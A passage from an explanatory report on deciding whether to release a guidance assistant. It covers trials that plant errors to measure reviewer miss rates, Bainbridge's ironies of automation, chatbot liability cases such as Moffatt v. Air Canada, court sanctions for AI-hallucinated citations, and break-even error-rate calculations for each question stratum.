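A team has to measure the share of errors that reviewers miss separately for common questions and exceptions. In the earlier example, staff asked the assistant 170 questions and received 2.7 wrong answers on common questions and 32 on exceptions. If reviewers miss 20% of the errors on common questions and 60% of those on exceptions, about 20 wrong answers get through, or 11.6% of all answers. A team that measured review only on common questions would apply the 20% rate to both kinds and expect seven, or 4.1%.

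Reviewers also spoil some right answers, which adds a second term:

(1 − error rate) × share of right answers that reviewers make wrong

If they spoil 2% of the 135 right answers in the example, almost three more wrong answers reach users.

A team can measure both shares by planting answers it already knows to be right or wrong. The best wrong answers are the assistant's own mistakes from development tests, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Each wrong answer also needs a correct version. One group of reviewers sees the wrong version and an equal group sees the correct one, so the team can compare results on the same question. A third group can answer without a draft, which shows how many errors reviewers make on their own.

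The planted answers should arrive in the normal queue at the normal pace. Reviewers should know about the trial but not which answers are planted. Someone has to intercept each planted answer after review, before it reaches an adviser or a school. The trial should measure whether the final answer was right, since a reviewer can reject a draft about Birchwood for its tone and still leave the wrong deadline in place.

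Planted errors should be about as common as the errors reviewers will see in use. Half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan contained errors, and so did 12 of the last 40 mammograms. People who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully, so these experiments could understate the share of errors that reviewers would miss with a more accurate assistant.

Small trials give wide ranges here too. If reviewers miss 18 of 30 planted errors on exceptions, the miss rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. If the assistant gets 40% of exceptions wrong, 17% to 30% of its answers on exceptions would still be wrong after review. The true range is wider if a few reviewers account for most of the results.

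### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Even a good result from such a trial may not last. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Automation removes that practice, yet the same people must handle the most unusual situations. They are also bad at staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong, which monitoring requires.

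Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Caddy's supervisors likewise learned the rules by looking things up and advising clients, but a trainee who receives approved answers does less of that work. Trainees who become supervisors may know the common rules well but have seldom had to search for an exception.

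The argument applies less directly to guidance than to a control room, because a supervisor who reads every question and its sources still gets some practice. An assistant can also teach, as it seems to have done for the support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. But those workers got faster at ordinary support chats, which is a different skill from noticing a missing clause. None of the experiments with wrong advice followed reviewers long enough to see whether they got worse.

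Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant manually for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. Reviewers of guidance could likewise answer a few exception questions each month from the documents alone, before seeing the assistant's draft. This would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

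## What a wrong answer costs, and when to release an assistant

An assistant that makes some errors can still be worth releasing if the time it saves outweighs the harm from wrong answers that reviewers miss. Much of that harm falls on people outside the organisation that decides whether to release it.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose the school grant is worth £10,000. If an officer wrongly tells Birchwood it is too late to apply, the school loses the money or spends staff time on an appeal. If an officer wrongly tells Ashgrove it has until 30 June, the school may prepare an application that cannot succeed, or hire someone in expectation of a grant it won't receive. In both cases the officer has to correct the advice and may face a complaint. The officer's employer may have to pay compensation and check past answers for the same mistake.

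A wrong refusal can look like a saving in the employer's accounts because the grant stays in its budget. A team that estimates costs from complaints and compensation payments will also undercount wrong refusals, since schools like Birchwood seldom complain.

This bias matters for exceptions because drafters often write them to protect people whom the general rule would treat badly. A school that opens in late March could hardly apply by the end of the month, so the guidance lets it apply until June. The medical travel deduction in the US food assistance programme and South Korea's transitional provision for companies serve the same purpose. An assistant that leaves out such an exception denies someone an entitlement. Counter-exceptions and exclusions more often take something away, so an assistant that leaves one out promises too much. The best-known legal case about a chatbot concerned such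 a promise.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not cover requests made after travel.

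Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that a loss resulted. Air Canada raised three main defences:

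- It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.
- It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- It relied on its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

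The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement price. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The second defence is the most relevant here because a retrieval-augmented assistant also links its answers to their sources. The link did not protect the airline. A court might expect more checking from a professional than from a grieving customer, but the client who receives the professional's advice is in much the same position as Moffatt.

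The case does not show how often such assistants fail, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may have returned text that an employee had written. The tribunal made no finding that the chatbot hallucinated, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an example of AI hallucination.

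### Liability rulings since 2024

In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

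That case concerned damage to third parties' reputations, not bad advice, so it is only indirect evidence about guidance assistants. Still, both decisions rejected the argument that the reader could have checked the information. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that rulings on generative AI remain few. In South Africa, for example, no reported case has tested a company's liability for its chatbot. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha expect courts there to apply existing law and reach a result similar to the Canadian tribunal's.

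Neither ruling involved an internal assistant whose answers staff pass on to clients. An employer would probably be liable for that advice as it would for any other wrong advice from its staff. PYMNTS reports that regulators and insurers, as well as courts, are making businesses pay for chatbot errors. Before release, an employer should ask its insurer whether its professional liability policy covers advice that an assistant drafted.

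### Court sanctions for AI errors in legal filings

Court records provide the best public count of AI errors that a professional failed to catch. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

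The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The most recent figures could still rise as more decisions come to light.

Most entries do not lead to a fine. The table uses US figures from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026).

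| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 524 | 668 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Disciplinary referrals | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of entries with a monetary sanction fell by half, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. About 60% of the entries in both years involved people representing themselves, so a change in who made the errors does not explain the fall.

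Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 158 had a penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Clients can lose more than their lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a federal court punished a lawyer's conduct by entering a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits.

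These figures include both invented citations and real cases cited for something the court did not decide. The second error appears in about 42% of the matters on the tracker that Demir cites. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case misused in this way passes a standard citation check.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said the problem now often takes the form of false statements about real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. In one of those five, the lawyer claimed that a decision had reversed a sanction when it had affirmed one. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, partly for evasive answers about using AI.

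A Delaware case shows how such errors can survive correction. A lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief, and a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations before it was filed. The other side then pointed out that its quotations did not exist. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. An employer's precautions can therefore reduce its share of the cost even when they fail to stop the error.

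Courts and regulators disagree about whether AI needs new rules. According to Demir, Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to confirm that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar certificate in 2024 and decided that existing rules were enough.

None of these counts measures the harm from misapplied rules. A lawyer who quotes a real rule accurately but overlooks an exception has made an ordinary legal mistake, and a court would normally just reject the argument. The same applies to a lawyer who cites law from the wrong jurisdiction. The ABA Journal reports a warning that AI tools might give case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for such mistakes, but Birchwood has no opponent with a reason to tell it about the June deadline.

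### The break-even error rate

A team can compare savings and harm with a short calculation. Suppose the assistant saves ten minutes of staff time per question, worth £6, and a wrong answer that survives review costs £500. That cost is an average over everyone affected. For example, nine errors in ten might cost £50 to put right and the tenth £4,550. The value of the assistant per question is then:

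value = time saved − (error rate × share of errors that review misses × cost per surviving error)

Setting the value to zero gives the highest error rate at which the assistant still pays for itself:

break-even error rate = time saved ÷ (share of errors that review misses × cost per surviving error)

If review catches half of the errors, this is £6 ÷ (0.5 × £500), or 2.4%. Without review it is 1.2%.

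Review also takes time, and the team has to subtract the cost of that time from the saving. If each review costs £2, the break-even error rate falls from 2.4% to 1.6%. At £3 it is 1.2%, the same as without review. At £6 review cancels the whole saving, so the assistant can't save money at any error rate.

The cost of an error is usually the least certain figure, and the break-even error rate depends heavily on it. If the true cost is £2,000 instead of £500, the break-even rate falls from 2.4% to 0.6%. It may be easier to start with the error rate and calculate the break-even cost. If testing suggests an error rate of 4%, the assistant pays for itself only if a surviving error costs less than £6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.04), or £300. Experts who cannot put an exact price on a wrong answer may still agree that it costs more than £300.

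By this measure, the assistant in the selection example would be a poor investment. It answered 20.4% of the questions it received incorrectly, so its errors would cost about £51 per question, while it would save only £6 per question. This comparison is too generous to the staff because it assumes they would have made no errors without the assistant.

### How one expensive stratum changes the result

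A single break-even rate can mislead if some errors cost far more than others. In the example below, 5% of questions are about whether a school must repay a grant. A wrong answer to one of these costs £20,000 and, as before, review catches half of the errors.

| | Other questions | Repayment questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Value of time saved | £5,700 | £300 | £6,000 |
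| Errors that survive review | 4.75 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Cost of those errors | £2,375 | £25,000 | £27,375 |
| Net result | +£3,325 | −£24,700 | −£21,375 |

The overall error rate of 1.2% is half the limit of 2.4%, yet the assistant loses more than £21,000 per 1,000 questions. If it declined all the repayment questions, it would gain £3,325.

The break-even rate for repayment questions alone is £6 ÷ (0.5 × £20,000), or 0.06%. A team would need a perfect score on about 6,400 repayment questions to show that the assistant meets this limit. Ordinary tests are too small for that, so the team should keep repayment questions away from the assistant, however well it performs.

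### A release rule for each stratum

Before testing, the team uses this calculation to set a limit for each stratum from its own savings, costs and review results. It then tests each stratum separately. A stratum passes only if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below the limit, because the measured rate could be low by luck.

The next table applies the rule to three strata with 150 test questions each. Time saved is net of review time, and it is greater for exceptions because they take longer to look up.

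| Stratum | Time saved | Errors review misses | Cost per surviving error | Limit | Wrong in test | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | £6 | 20% | £500 | 6% | 3 (2%) | 5.7% |
| Exceptions | £15 | 60% | £500 | 5% | 6 (4%) | 8.5% |
| Repayments | £15 | 60% | £20,000 | 0.125% | 0 | 2.5% |

The general-rule stratum passes narrowly. The repayments stratum fails despite a perfect score, and the exceptions stratum fails even though its measured error rate is below the limit. If the error rate on exceptions stayed at 4%, the test would need more than 1,800 questions to bring the upper end below 5%, so it would be better to improve the assistant and test it on new questions. With one error in 150, the upper end would be 3.7% and the exceptions stratum would pass.

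The error rate here is the share of answered questions that the assistant gets wrong. An assistant that abstains more often may pass more easily, but it saves less time, so the team needs to check that the total saving still covers the cost of building and running it.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, such as a family losing its home because an adviser overlooked an exception. For these, the team can set a maximum error rate without putting a price on the harm, or exclude the topic.

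### Four ways to act on the results

| Option | What staff receive | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Drafted answers on every topic | Errors that survive review |
| Restrict the topics | Drafted answers on some topics, and a referral on the rest | Excluded questions that the assistant fails to recognise |
| Show passages only | Search results without a drafted answer | Exceptions that the search misses |
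| Do not release | The existing process | Existing errors and delays |

Full release is reasonable if every stratum passes. If some fail, the release decision depends on whether the assistant can recognise the risky questions before it answers them. Repayment questions are fairly easy to recognise, because people who ask them usually mention repayment. Exception questions are much harder, because a question like "Has Birchwood missed the deadline?" seems to be about the general rule.

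In the example, then, the team can't release the assistant for general-rule questions about the grant deadline and withhold it for exceptions, so it has to make one decision for the whole topic. The team could read the guidance to find which topics have no exceptions, let the assistant draft answers on those, and have it show only retrieved passages on the others.

Showing only passages saves less time, but it suits an assistant whose search reliably finds exceptions and whose model does not reliably apply them. If the search often misses exceptions, the team should improve it before releasing anything.

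### Comparing the assistant with staff

One objection to all these limits is that they compare the assistant with perfection, when staff make mistakes too and clients suffer while they wait for an answer. In the Vals AI test, lawyers scored lower for accuracy than the AI products, and unaided caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment answered only 49% of questions correctly. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada and spoke to a person who quoted the bereavement fare, but there is no evidence that this person mentioned the rule about claims after travel. The tribunal's decision also contains small arithmetic errors, and the fares and charges it lists imply damages of $670.88, not $650.88.

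The objection is right, and the calculation can include it. The harm that counts is the increase in wrong answers over the existing process:

break-even error rate = (time saved ÷ cost per surviving error + error rate without the assistant) ÷ share of errors that review misses

For exceptions in the table above, the value of time saved (£15) divided by the cost of a wrong answer (£500) is 3%. If staff without the assistant also get 3% of these questions wrong, the limit rises from 5% to 10%, and the exceptions stratum passes. The team should add the value of faster answers to the time saved, especially where a client could miss a deadline while waiting.

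Staff errors can justify releasing an imperfect assistant only if the team measures them as carefully as the assistant's errors. Staff have to answer the same questions as the assistant, and graders have to use the same answer key for both. Staff also need access to everything they normally use, which for a regional officer includes asking the central experts. A silent trial provides a fair comparison because the assistant and the expert team both answer every question.

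Errors by staff and errors by the assistant can also have different consequences, even at the same rate. If one officer misremembers the deadline, another may get it right, and a school that asks twice may discover the mistake. An assistant that misses the exception will probably give the same wrong answer to every officer who asks, so a single fault can affect every new school in the country. But the team can find all the affected answers in the logs and correct the fault once, which is rarely possible with advice that staff gave from memory.

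The measured staff error rate has its own margin of error. In the example, the exceptions stratum passes only if staff get at least 2.1% of exception questions wrong without the assistant. If their true error rate is 1%, the limit is 6.7%. That is below the 8.5% that the test could not rule out, so the team should show passages instead.
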